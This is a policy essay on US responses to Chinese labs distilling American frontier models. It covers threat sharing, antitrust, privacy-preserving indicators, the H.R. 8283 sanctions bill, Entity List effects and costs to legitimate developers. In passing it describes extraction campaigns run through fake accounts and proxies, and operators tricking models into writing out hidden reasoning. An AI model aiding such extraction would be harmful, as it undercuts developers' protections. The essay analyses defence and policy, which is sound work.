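In June, Trump signed NSPM-11, a national security directive that mostly deals with how quickly the armed forces adopt AI. It also told the Defense Secretary, the head of the NSA and others to develop protocols with "willing private-sector companies" for protecting frontier models against theft and copying, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. Companies can therefore decline to take part. The directive asked the FBI and the offices that coordinate intelligence and cyber policy to keep up "deep, proactive" partnerships with the industry. A classified annex was to follow within 90 days.

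The main public result so far is the joint advisory of 8 September, issued 138 days after NSTM-4. SecureWorld calls it the government's most detailed public account of the campaigns. MeriTalk reports that the advisory listed xAI's Grok among the targets, along with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to OffSeq's *US agencies warn China is systematically extracting frontier AI capabilities*, the agencies also urged companies to share information about campaigns with one another, and wanted cloud providers, aggregators and infrastructure companies to help defend against them.

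The advisory was probably useful to a small aggregator that had never looked for distillation, because it explained the warning signs and gave the company a reason to act. It would have been less useful to Anthropic, which had been tracking such campaigns for months. A public advisory also can't include many details of live operations, because the labs read it too. If the agencies published the address of a proxy server, its operator would move it the same day.

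Private warnings could be faster and more specific. The FBI could tell a developer's security team that a named reseller was about to open accounts for a lab, without saying how it knew. For more sensitive information, the developer would need employees with security clearances. Because these warnings would stay private, outsiders can't judge how far the White House has kept its April promise.

Just Security notes that on 24 April, the day after the memo, the State Department reportedly instructed diplomats to warn their foreign counterparts about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Such warnings could help where proxy operators rent servers or register companies abroad, since an American developer can't inspect a foreign company register or seize a server.

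More proposals may come from Congress. On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on Chinese AI models. The longest of its five groups of recommendations is "Share Threat Information and Strengthen Defenses". Several of the 12 recommendations would also give buyers more information. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) mentions an AI "bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. This would show a company whether it was using a Chinese model, but not whether the model's developer had distilled an American one.

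### Why rivals hesitate to warn each other

A warning from another developer can be the most useful kind, because that developer has just seen the same operators. Suppose a lab divides a campaign evenly between three developers, and each has a 40% chance of noticing its part within a week. Sharing what they find would reduce each developer's chance of missing its part from 60% to about 22% (0.6³), the chance that all three miss the campaign. This assumes that their chances are independent and the operators leave similar traces at all three, for instance by reusing payment cards.

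But these companies are competitors, and the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal whatever the justification ("per se"). They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. An injured customer or rival can sue for three times its losses.

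Suppose Anthropic tells OpenAI that a reseller in Singapore has opened 5,000 accounts that send nearly identical prompts. That is a security warning, and a court would probably accept it. If Anthropic adds that the reseller spends $2 million a month at a 30% discount, it has also revealed its pricing to a competitor. If the two companies then agree not to serve the reseller, the reseller can call this a boycott, and it has good reason to sue if it was innocent.

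Felstead (2025) identifies three antitrust concerns about cooperation between AI labs: limits on output, division of markets and the exchange of information. A narrow warning about fraudulent accounts raises only the last concern. Such warnings would likely survive a court's scrutiny, according to Just Security, but a lawyer would have to assess each one on its facts. An article in Lawfare argues that the perception of risk alone can deter a cautious company.

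American developers exchange such information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that antitrust law had made members wary even of discussing ways to spot distillation, and that they had not yet talked about countermeasures. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), which quotes him, also notes that neither SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, nor any start-up is a member. A lab could therefore use Grok or a small aggregator without the provider telling the Forum's members.

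Antitrust law may not be the only obstacle to sharing. Just Security acknowledges that competition and personal rivalry also limit cooperation. A developer that reports a campaign to its rivals reveals something about its detection methods and perhaps its weaknesses. Some companies already share information. Anthropic said in February that industry partners had seen the same actors on their platforms and had helped it identify the labs. Clearer law would let willing companies share more, but it would not make reluctant companies share.

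### The precedent from cyber security

Companies once had the same worry about sharing information on hackers. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, found that lawyers were advising companies against sharing cyber threat information with competitors. In April 2014 the two agencies issued a joint statement that antitrust should not be "a roadblock" to legitimate sharing.

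Such a statement binds only the agencies that make it, so private plaintiffs and state authorities could still have sued. Congress addressed this 20 months later in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempted sharing certain cyber threat information, or helping another company against a threat, from antitrust law. The Act also protects companies from other lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules. It shares the initials CISA with a federal agency, but the two are separate.

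It is unclear how far the 2015 Act covers distillation. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) argues that no equivalent protection exists for AI threats, and Just Security agrees. The Act's text partly supports them, because it excludes conduct that "solely involves" breaking consumer terms of service. A warning about stolen credentials would probably be protected, since an operator who logs in with them does more than break the terms. But a lab that pays for ordinary subscriptions and trains on the answers may only have broken the terms, so a warning about it may not be protected.

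The Act's future is uncertain too. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it that November in the law that reopened the government (Data Protection Report, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*). The latest extension runs only to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035 in the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law*, 2026), and they cite AI threats as a reason for urgency (Geller, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, 2026). But Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Homeland Security committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in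 Senate stalemate*, 2026).

Legal protection doesn't guarantee that companies will share. CISA runs an automated system for exchanging threat indicators under the Act. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through it fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because an important contributor stopped taking part. An exchange on distillation among five or six large developers would be just as vulnerable to one of them leaving.

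The Justice Department and the FTC could issue a new antitrust statement on AI without waiting for Congress. Companies have had less guidance since December 2024, when the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on a replacement. CEI, a free-market think tank, said companies had been left "grasping in the dark" and asked for a safe harbour for work on AI safety and security. RAND and several other research groups also asked for guidance on AI. Just Security reported that the agencies had issued none by August, and they appear to have issued none since.

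### A safe harbour for AI companies

In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill modelled on the 2015 Act. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law. Companies could exchange information or help each other to counter listed AI security risks, including distillation by certain foreign entities. They could also agree to delay or limit the release, use or development of AI to reduce those risks.

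A company claiming the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of its conduct served another purpose. A company receiving information would need internal controls to limit other uses of it. For example, a developer could use a rival's warning to search for fraudulent accounts, but its sales team could not use it to find customers. The exemption would not cover price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts or sharing prices.

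The boycott exception could make it legally risky for companies to agree on bans. If Anthropic warned OpenAI about a reseller and OpenAI decided independently to ban it, both would probably be safe. If they agreed in advance that a ban by one would mean a ban by both, the reseller could argue that this was a boycott. The companies might answer that they had agreed to limit the "use" of their models, which the bill allows if they notify the Justice Department first. But that notice is meant for planned restrictions and would be awkward for bans that have to happen within hours. It would be safer to share the evidence and let each company decide for itself. This is also better for customers, because one developer's mistake would be less likely to cut off an honest business everywhere.

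The definition of distillation is a less obvious problem. It covers only distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or by an entity that one of them owns, controls or directs, and only if it significantly threatens national security. DeepSeek and Moonshot are private companies, and in September the agencies said only that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, which falls short of control. A developer might still qualify because a distilled model could help somebody build a cyber weapon, another listed risk. But the developer would have to prove that in court, and its lawyers would have to consider it before anyone sent a warning. H.R. 8283 covers any company with headquarters in a country of concern, and borrowing that test would remove much of the doubt.

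Delays carry a much greater risk of collusion. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to hold back their best models for six months, customers would have less choice and might pay more for older models, as usually happens with a cartel. The companies would have to tell the Justice Department beforehand but would not have to wait for approval, and the notice would be exempt from public disclosure. If they proved good faith, the government could stop them only by showing that the agreement would probably increase AI security risks overall, so evidence of higher prices would not be enough.

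Just Security argues for including delays because rival labs have to wait to copy a new model through distillation if only trusted partners can use it at first. But if another company releases an equally good model to everyone, the labs can copy that one instead, so a limited release works only if the leading developers coordinate. Without an exemption, a court might treat an agreement to limit releases as an illegal limit on output. Just Security says the safeguards make abuse "highly unlikely". Its article comes from the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors on the text.

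The case for exempting warnings from antitrust law is much stronger than the case for exempting delays. Companies can exchange the addresses and payment details behind a campaign without discussing prices or products, and a court can check whether they did. A court would find it harder to judge whether rivals delayed a product for security or for profit. Congress could exempt only warnings, or it could also exempt delays that the Justice Department approves before they start.

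The idea also had some support in the annual defence bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption there earlier in the year, before further negotiations. In the House, Representative Bob Latta offered *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives), which protected exchanges of information about coordinated delays. The July bill goes further and protects the agreements themselves.

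### Customers' prompts and records

Even with a full antitrust exemption, a developer that warned a rival could be sued under privacy law. IAPS lists both data privacy and antitrust among the possible barriers to cooperation that H.R. 8283 does not address, and the Schiff–Banks bill changes only antitrust law.

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits when companies that carry or store messages for the public may disclose them. One exception lets a company disclose what is necessary to protect its own rights or property, which might cover a report on a campaign against its model. That exception would be hard to justify for prompts that could help only a competitor. Names and payment details have less protection, and a company may give them to another company more freely than to the government. Congress wrote the Act before chatbots existed, so lawyers may disagree about how it applies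 to them. European customers have further rights under European data protection law.

The accounts in an extraction campaign can contain a great deal of private material from people who have nothing to do with it. Proxy networks also carry ordinary customers' requests, and Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek relayed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. If Anthropic had copied every prompt from those accounts to other developers or to the FBI, it would have spread these customers' private data. Some customers of Chinese proxy services may also be dissidents, whom a leaked report could endanger.

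Companies can give most warnings without sharing full conversations. CNAS suggests that they share account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and "hashed" prompts. A hash function turns text into a short code that is impractical to reverse. If two developers get the same code, they can tell that they received the same prompt without showing it to each other.

Hashing whole prompts would be easy to evade, however, because changing one word produces a different code. The distillers who targeted Anthropic already sent many variations of the same prompt. Developers could instead hash every run of five consecutive words. A 40-word prompt contains 36 such runs, and changing one word in the middle alters five of them, so 31 of the 36 codes, or 86%, would still match. A long match would justify a closer look, though honest customers who copied a popular prompt from a website would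 also match.

Hashing protects network addresses much less well. The older and still common type of internet address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so an ordinary computer can hash them all in under an hour and find which one produced a given code. Anyone with a list of likely email addresses or telephone numbers can test them in the same way. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this, but only if the companies comparing codes can't use the key.

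Providers could send indicators through a secure connection to an independent clearing house, which would tell two providers only that their indicators matched. It could admit cloud platforms, aggregators and start-ups that don't belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and it could keep sales information out of the exchange. American banks have shared warnings about cyber threats in a similar way, through an industry body, since 1999. The clearing house would be a target for hackers, including hackers working for the states whose labs it was tracking, so it should delete indicators once they are out of date.

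The 2015 Act offers a sensible minimum standard for handling the contents. Before sharing a cyber threat indicator, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. For an extraction campaign, that would usually mean sending the repeated part of a prompt and leaving out whatever an individual customer had typed. Investigators who needed the rest could ask a court for a warrant, as they do for other people's messages.

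## Can penalties deter labs and middlemen abroad?

A provider that catches a lab can close its accounts, but only a government can freeze the lab's money or stop other companies from supplying it. So far the United States has accused labs without penalising them. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, wrote in mid-October that no Chinese open-weight company had been added to the Entity List over distillation, and that still seems to be true in December. Two labs that Anthropic accused, Zhipu (Z.AI) and SenseTime, were already on the list, but BIS had listed them for other reasons.

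The main proposal to change this is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in April with John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China.

### What the bill would punish

The bill treats training on a model's outputs as a model extraction attack if the terms of use forbid it, whatever the volume and even without fraud. A student in Paris who paid for an account in her own name and trained a small model on 500 answers would have carried out an attack if the terms forbade it. She would also count as an "entity of concern", a term that covers companies based in or directed from China or Russia and any foreign person who attempts an attack, but not an American student who did the same.

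*美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) cites critics who object that terms of service are private contracts, which differ between companies and change often. They want the bill to cover only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. That would spare the student and exclude few large campaigns, since nearly all those Anthropic has described relied on fake accounts.

Investigators can rarely see what a lab does with the answers, so the bill lets them infer its purpose from the circumstances. It lists four:

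- the volume, pattern, coordination or timing of the queries
- a concentration on particular capabilities
- the coordinated use of several accounts
- a match between the queries and the development schedule of another model

MiniMax used fake accounts to collect mostly coding answers from Claude ahead of a model release, and that campaign fits all four. But a foreign company that tests Claude heavily before launching its own product could fit three of them without training on any of Claude's answers. The bill sets no standard for how strong the inference must be.

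The definition depends on "querying", so a lab that buys saved transcripts, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, has probably not carried out an attack as defined.

The bill creates a second category for middlemen, the "fraudulent account network provider". It covers any foreign entity that knowingly provides accounts that let entities of concern use closed models despite the owner's location restrictions. A provider can fall into this category even if its customers aren't distilling the models. Because the bill counts everyone located in China as an entity of concern, a proxy service that sells access to Claude to hobbyists in Shanghai would qualify.

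The bill makes an exception for services that disguise a user's location so that people in countries of concern can use the internet for free expression. These services do not become fraudulent account network providers "on the basis of this activity alone". A company that sells virtual private networks to Chinese dissidents would therefore be exempt, but it would lose that exemption if it also sold them Claude accounts.

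But middlemen outside China may escape penalties. The bill as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives would require the government to look for account networks among entities of concern. An independently owned reseller in Singapore is not an entity of concern unless a Chinese company directs it or it takes part in an attack itself. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies counts as a "location" restriction when the customer is a subsidiary in Singapore.

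### From assessment to penalty

Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the State Department and the agencies that oversee export policy would have to determine who carried out attacks and who ran account networks. They would also have to identify any government bodies that helped, estimate the number of attempted attacks over two years, and locate the networks' offices and data centres where possible. A report to Congress would follow by day 210, with updates for three years.

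Just Security calls the bill "process-heavy" but says the process is useful, because the government usually doesn't disclose the evidence behind its sanctions and Entity List decisions. A report could also establish how much a particular lab depended on distillation, which the public record doesn't show. That would help officials match the penalty to the conduct.

The State Department would also publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of those it found to have conducted or directed attacks in the past year. The list would not include middlemen who only sold accounts. According to 何, critics say the bill sets too low a standard of evidence and could leave the government relying on AI companies' own disclosures. They want a public summary of the evidence for each accusation. But model owners such as Anthropic or OpenAI could limit what a summary contained, because they can keep their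 confidential information off the list.

A court can block a listing if the evidence for it is thin, as happened with Xiaomi, another lab that Anthropic accused. In January 2021 the Defense Department put the company on a list of firms linked to the Chinese military, citing among other things an award to its founder. A federal judge blocked the listing in March, and the department dropped it in May.

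Within 210 days of becoming law, the bill would require the End-User Review Committee, the group of agencies that decides on Entity List listings, to vote on whether to add attackers, the middlemen who helped them, and companies at least 50% owned by them. But this requirement covers only attacks after the assessment is complete. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and the agencies used all their time, they would complete the assessment on 30 June and vote on 30 July, so the compulsory vote would cover a single month of attacks. A lab that stopped in June could avoid it, however much it had collected before. This limit may be meant to give labs a chance to stop, or it may be a drafting mistake.

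The blocking sanctions do cover earlier attacks. The President "may" freeze a listed lab's property and prohibit Americans from dealing with it, with exceptions for food, medicine, humanitarian aid and intelligence work. Just Security argues that this discretion creates leverage, because the President can hold back the sanctions if the lab abandons its fake accounts and makes verifiable commitments. But a lab may conclude that optional sanctions will never be imposed.

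### Has the House passed it?

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 on 22 April, as part of what the Select Committee on China called a package of export control legislation. In July, 虎嗅网's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026) reported that the House had passed it, but this seems to confuse the committee with the full chamber. Later that month 何 mentioned only the committee's approval, and in mid-November Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging passage.

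Huizenga also tried to attach the bill to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress nearly always passes. His June amendment, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, was almost identical to the original but gave the lead role to the Commerce Department instead of the State Department. The House doesn't appear to have voted on it. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a list of amendments for the floor, includes a different Huizenga proposal, on sharing missile technology with Australia and Britain.

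The model-theft bill, H.R. 8283, is not law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless Congress passes it by 3 January, alone or inside another bill. The full House had passed its defence bill by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with the Senate committee's version. The December text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has nine divisions. None is named after the model-theft bill, but the one called "Other Matters" could include parts of it.

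The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that the bill would cost $35 million through 2031, including the cost of five full-time-equivalent staff. It assessed the committee's amended version, which would also require Commerce to share threat information with American model owners. The office expected more refusals of export licences, but expected "very few additional people and entities" to face penalties.

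### What the government can do already

Perpetrators of extraction are already largely eligible for the Entity List and blocking sanctions, although FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, says the bill would make them eligible. The bill would mainly add deadlines, a public record and a clear instruction from Congress that extraction is a reason to use these powers.

| Tool | What somebody must show | What the penalty reaches |
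|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Specific facts suggesting that the party threatens US security or foreign policy | Supplies of goods, software and technology covered by the EAR |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A national emergency over a foreign threat, and conduct that fits the President's order | Property and payments within reach of Americans and American banks |
| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act | Knowing involvement in, or benefit from, significant theft of trade secrets that threatens the US | At least five sanctions from a menu; frozen assets and visa bans for individuals |
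| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Access without authorisation, or to parts of a system that were off limits | People and assets that American courts can reach |
| Trade secret law | A secret, reasonable efforts to protect it, and improper acquisition | Damages, injunctions and prison, within the same limits |

The Entity List has the lowest standard of proof. The End-User Review Committee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that a company has acted against American interests or might do so, and it can rely on classified evidence. Anthropic's reports on the fake accounts, together with any intelligence the NSA has, would probably be enough. The committee adds a company by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote, so any one agency can block a removal. That makes it harder to offer to remove a lab in return for good behaviour.

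The emergency powers are more severe. Under a national emergency that President Obama declared in 2015, Treasury can already sanction foreigners behind certain harmful cyber activities, including large-scale theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. It is debatable whether paying for a model's answers under a false name qualifies. Just Security recommends Entity List designation first, then a sanctions programme specifically for distillation, with intermediate measures before freezing a lab's property.

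Even full sanctions might not stop Americans from downloading a lab's published models. The emergency powers law does not let the President restrict trade in "informational materials", and in 2020 two federal judges relied partly on that exception to block restrictions on TikTok. Nobody has settled whether model weights count as informational materials, but a company that depended on them would argue that they do.

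The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act works well against operators who log in with stolen credentials, but less well against those who open and pay for their own accounts. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that a police officer who took money to search a database had not broken the Act, because he was entitled to use the database. Someone who trains a model on answers obtained through a valid account seems to be in a similar position. The provider has a better case once it has banned the operator. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that a company broke the Act when it kept collecting data from Facebook after being told to stop and having its IP address blocked.

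Wire fraud law may fit fake accounts better. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a contractor who lied to win painting work on a Philadelphia bridge and railway station, even though he did the work. By the same reasoning, a proxy operator who lies about where a customer is could be guilty of fraud even if Anthropic receives the full price.

China does not extradite its citizens to the United States, so an engineer in Hangzhou who stays in China has little to fear from any of these prosecutions. 虎嗅网 makes a similar point about the computer fraud law.

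### Is a model's answer a trade secret?

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act and ordinary trade secret claims both require a trade secret, which federal law defines as information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A single answer from Claude is unlikely to qualify, because Anthropic sells answers to anyone it accepts as a customer, doesn't require them to keep the answers private and, like OpenAI, generally gives customers the rights to them. Federal law also treats reverse engineering as a proper way to learn a secret.

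Collecting millions of a model's answers might count as stealing a trade secret, even if collecting a few would not. Compulife, an American company, sold life insurance quotations from a private database, and anyone could look up individual quotations free on a public website. Competitors used a program to collect more than 43 million of them. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that taking so many could amount to stealing the database, even though each quotation was public. Alibaba's operators collected over 151 million exchanges with Claude in three months. They used false names, which helps the case against them because trade secret law counts misrepresentation as an improper means.

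The comparison with Compulife is imperfect because its competitors copied part of a database, whereas nobody can rebuild Claude's weights from its answers. Anthropic would have to persuade a court that the secret was Claude's general ability, or some part of it such as its way of repairing software. Courts expect the owner to identify a secret precisely, and "how Claude thinks" would probably be too vague.

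A legal claim over hidden reasoning is stronger than one over ordinary answers. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the full chain of thought from customers, spend money on protecting it and have measured how much it helps a student model. Operators who trick a model into writing it out take something the company never offered to sell. A lawyer choosing a test case would therefore probably start with the campaign OpenAI detected in July.

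The company must then show that the lab acquired or used the secret. 虎嗅网 notes that it is hard to connect collected outputs with a rival model's abilities. Proof of acquisition might be enough for liability, but damages usually depend on what the lab gained or the owner lost, and the evidence for that is on the lab's servers in China.

American courts can hear such a case if part of the theft took place in the United States, and queries to a data centre in Virginia should meet that condition. But the winner still has to collect the money. A judgment against Alibaba would matter because it has American assets and investors, while one against an unknown shell company would be worth nothing.

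### Did American labs do the same?

Chinese officials and many developers say that American companies have no standing to complain because they trained their own models on other people's writing without asking. There is some truth in this. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books. Reddit sued Anthropic the same year, alleging that it had breached the site's terms by taking users' posts to train Claude. Reddit said Anthropic's software had accessed the site more than 100,000 times after the company claimed to have stopped. If Moonshot commits theft when it breaks a website's terms to get training data, Reddit can fairly ask why Anthropic should be judged differently.

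This objection would probably fail in court, because a defendant can't usually excuse its conduct by pointing to how the plaintiff treated somebody else. The two cases also differ, because the judge in the authors' case decided that training on lawfully bought books was fair use and objected to the pirated copies. The distillers' use of stolen cards, borrowed identities and fake companies is comparable to that piracy.

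The objection matters more in diplomacy and in Congress. A bill that punishes any breach of terms of service invites the comparison, and foreign governments that want to protect their own publishers may have little sympathy for Anthropic. A bill that punished only fraud would be easier to defend.

### What listing did to Zhipu

BIS put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, saying that its AI research supported China's military modernisation. A year later the company raised more than $500 million on the Hong Kong stock exchange. In June 2026 it released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that CAISI judged similar to an OpenAI model about six months older. Anthropic says the company was still extracting answers from Claude that summer.

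This is less surprising given what the list covers. It cuts off American goods, software and technology, and many foreign products made with them, unless BIS grants a licence. It doesn't by itself stop a company from:

- querying a model over the internet, which BIS has treated as a service
- downloading published software and open-weight models
- using Chinese chips, or American chips that it already owns
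- raising money from investors outside the United States
- giving its own models away

Zhipu also lost less than the word "blacklist" suggests. BIS already required licences to send the most advanced chips to anyone in China, so listing mostly cut off the company's access to ordinary equipment and software. In January 2026 Zhipu released an image model that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei's chips. Listing may hurt a company more now than in 2025, because BIS has begun to consider licences to sell some advanced chips to other Chinese buyers.

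Zhipu's case shows that a lab can stay close to the frontier while on the list, though nobody can say how good GLM-5.2 would have been without the listing, and Zhipu might have caught up sooner. Being listed did not deter SenseTime from buying transcripts either. It has been on the list since 2019 for its part in surveillance in Xinjiang.

A lab that is already listed also has no reason to fear being listed again. Suppose an extraction campaign would earn a lab $20 million and being listed would cost it $100 million. The lab should forgo the campaign only if it thinks the campaign raises its chance of being listed by more than 20 percentage points. Zhipu was already listed, so its chance could not rise at all. To influence it, Washington would have to threaten a harsher penalty or offer a way off the list.

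By contrast, Fujian Jinhua's plans for mass production collapsed after BIS listed the state-backed memory chip maker in October 2018. Jinhua depended on American manufacturing machines and the engineers who maintained them, and the suppliers withdrew their staff. Shortly after the listing, prosecutors charged the company with stealing trade secrets from the American firm Micron, but in 2024 a judge acquitted it because the government had not proved its case. The listing had harmed Jinhua more than five years earlier, on much weaker proof, which is why officials like the tool and its targets consider it unfair.

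### Which labs have something to lose?

The effect of a penalty depends on how much the lab needs from the United States. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund and gives its models away, so freezing its dollar accounts would probably not hurt it much. MiniMax is more vulnerable. It earned about 70% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first nine months of 2025, much of it from consumer apps, and blocking sanctions would require Apple and Google to drop those apps. Xiaomi uses American processors and Google's Android software in its phones, and a listing could hurt its phone business abroad as it hurt Huawei's.

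Alibaba has the most to lose from penalties but is also the hardest to punish. Its shares trade in New York, its cloud business buys foreign equipment, and many small American shops buy their goods through its websites. Freezing its assets would disrupt all three, so the threat may not be credible. A narrower penalty, such as a ban on supplying equipment to its AI division, would be easier to carry out.

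Threats have achieved little so far. The day after the White House's April memo, the State Department reportedly sent Beijing a formal message about distillation. Yet Anthropic's counts for Moonshot and DeepSeek were many times higher that summer than in February. Better detection may explain part of the rise. The rise is also weak evidence about whether penalties work, since nobody had imposed any.

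The best precedent for a threat that worked is from 2015, when American officials signalled that they were preparing sanctions over commercial hacking. Xi Jinping then agreed with Obama that neither government would carry out or knowingly support such hacking. The security company FireEye recorded fewer Chinese intrusions afterwards, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. A similar deal on distillation would be harder to reach, because private labs run the campaigns and American agencies say only that Beijing is probably aware of them.

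### Middlemen and the countries they work from

Proxy operators may be easier to deter than labs because they work for profit and many of them need servers, payment services and companies outside China. In May 2024 police in Singapore arrested Yunhe Wang, a Chinese citizen whom American prosecutors accused of running 911 S5. The service sold internet connections through about 19 million hijacked addresses, which hid its customers' locations. The US Treasury sanctioned Wang, two associates and three companies in Thailand. Wang was accused of infecting people's computers, which is more obviously criminal than reselling access to Claude, but the case shows that a middleman who keeps property abroad can be caught.

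Penalizing people abroad takes help from other governments, whose police enforce their own laws. In Singapore and Japan, where most of the accounts in Moonshot's relay scheme appeared to be, paying with stolen cards is a crime, but breaking Anthropic's terms of service usually is not. Singapore has already used its own fraud law in a case involving chips. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud for allegedly deceiving suppliers about who would receive servers that may have contained Nvidia processors, and it did not need to enforce American export rules to do so. American requests about proxy services will probably get further if they include evidence of card fraud, stolen credentials or false company documents.

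H.R. 8283 would require a diplomatic strategy for working with allies to detect and prevent attacks. According to 何, experts suggest agreeing common rules with Britain, Japan, Canada and France. Washington's recent actions may make agreement harder. Its June order on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models barred British and Japanese users as well as Chinese ones, and the model-theft bill would let it sanction a French start-up for breaking an American company's terms. An ally might reasonably ask for dependable access to American models in return for its help.

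Arrests and frozen payments raise operators' costs, which raises the price of resold access. They also carry less diplomatic risk than sanctions on a famous Chinese company. However, closing one operator will not end the trade, since tens of thousands of accounts can move to another service.

### How China could respond

In September China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on its distillation claims. China has several options, including a 2021 law that lets the government freeze the assets of people and companies involved in foreign sanctions, and lets Chinese firms sue those that carry out the sanctions. An American cloud company with operations in Shanghai could therefore be sued in China for refusing to serve a sanctioned lab, even though serving it could bring US penalties.

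China also controls most of the world's processing of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets in cars, electronics and weapons. On 29 September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Ten days later China announced broad new controls on rare earth exports. After Trump met Xi at the end of October, BIS suspended its rule for a year and China suspended the new controls. Officials who propose listing Alibaba or Moonshot will have to consider whether China would respond with export controls again.

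Chinese retaliation would largely miss OpenAI and Anthropic, since they don't sell their models in China. Companies such as Apple, Tesla and the defence contractors have the most to lose, because they manufacture or sell there or need Chinese magnets.

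## What would restrictions cost legitimate developers?

Most people affected by rules on model access have never distilled a model. Some would only have to fill in a form and wait a few days, but others would lose access to the model altogether.

### Who pays

The clearest example of developers suddenly losing access came in June, when Anthropic shut down Fable and Mythos after a Commerce Department order that Bloomberg Government called unprecedented. Developers who had built products on Fable, including American developers, got no warning and could not use the model for up to eighteen days. Switching to another model takes work because developers tune their prompts and tests to the one they have.

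Rules based on nationality most affect Chinese people who live abroad, and American AI depends on many of them. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022 about 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China. Even an ordinary identity check can exclude some people. OpenAI's check requires a document from a country OpenAI supports, so a Chinese student in Toronto with only a Chinese passport would need a colleague to verify their organisation.

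Location checks have gone wrong in similar ways. In December 2018 the messaging company Slack closed accounts it had linked to Iran and other sanctioned countries through their internet addresses. One belonged to a doctoral student in Vancouver. Slack apologised and admitted it had closed accounts by mistake.

Foreign subsidiaries can lose access because of their owners. As written, Anthropic's ownership rule bars Volvo Cars, a Swedish company majority-owned by the Chinese carmaker Geely, and Riot Games, a Los Angeles studio owned by Tencent. In November 2025 ByteDance's coding tool Trae stopped offering Claude, so programmers outside China lost access to the model through Trae because of who owned the tool. The rule is broad because Tencent could collect Claude's answers through a games studio as easily as through an office in Shenzhen.

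Much of the paperwork costs the same whatever a company's size, so it takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. An aggregator with $2 million in annual revenue would spend 10% of it on one compliance officer at $200,000, while a provider with $10 billion could hire fifty for 0.1%. Europe's data protection law shows that such costs can make a market more concentrated. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), found that websites cut their use of outside technology vendors by 15% in the week after enforcement began in 2018. They tended to drop the smaller vendors, so the market became 17% more concentrated. Most of the change had faded by the end of the year, except among advertising vendors.

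Safety researchers can be mistaken for distillers because they also send many similar prompts, sometimes far more than a typical distiller's account. A team that tests 500 forbidden requests in 20 disguised versions each, and tries each version ten times, sends 100,000 prompts, while the average account in Anthropic's February disclosure sent 667. Researchers who study distillation also have to carry it out. *The Distillation Game* used worked solutions from three closed models, and Hong and colleagues, from the National University of Singapore and Tencent, had GPT-5.2 grade a student model. Without such experiments, the public would know little about how well distillation works beyond what AI companies choose to publish.

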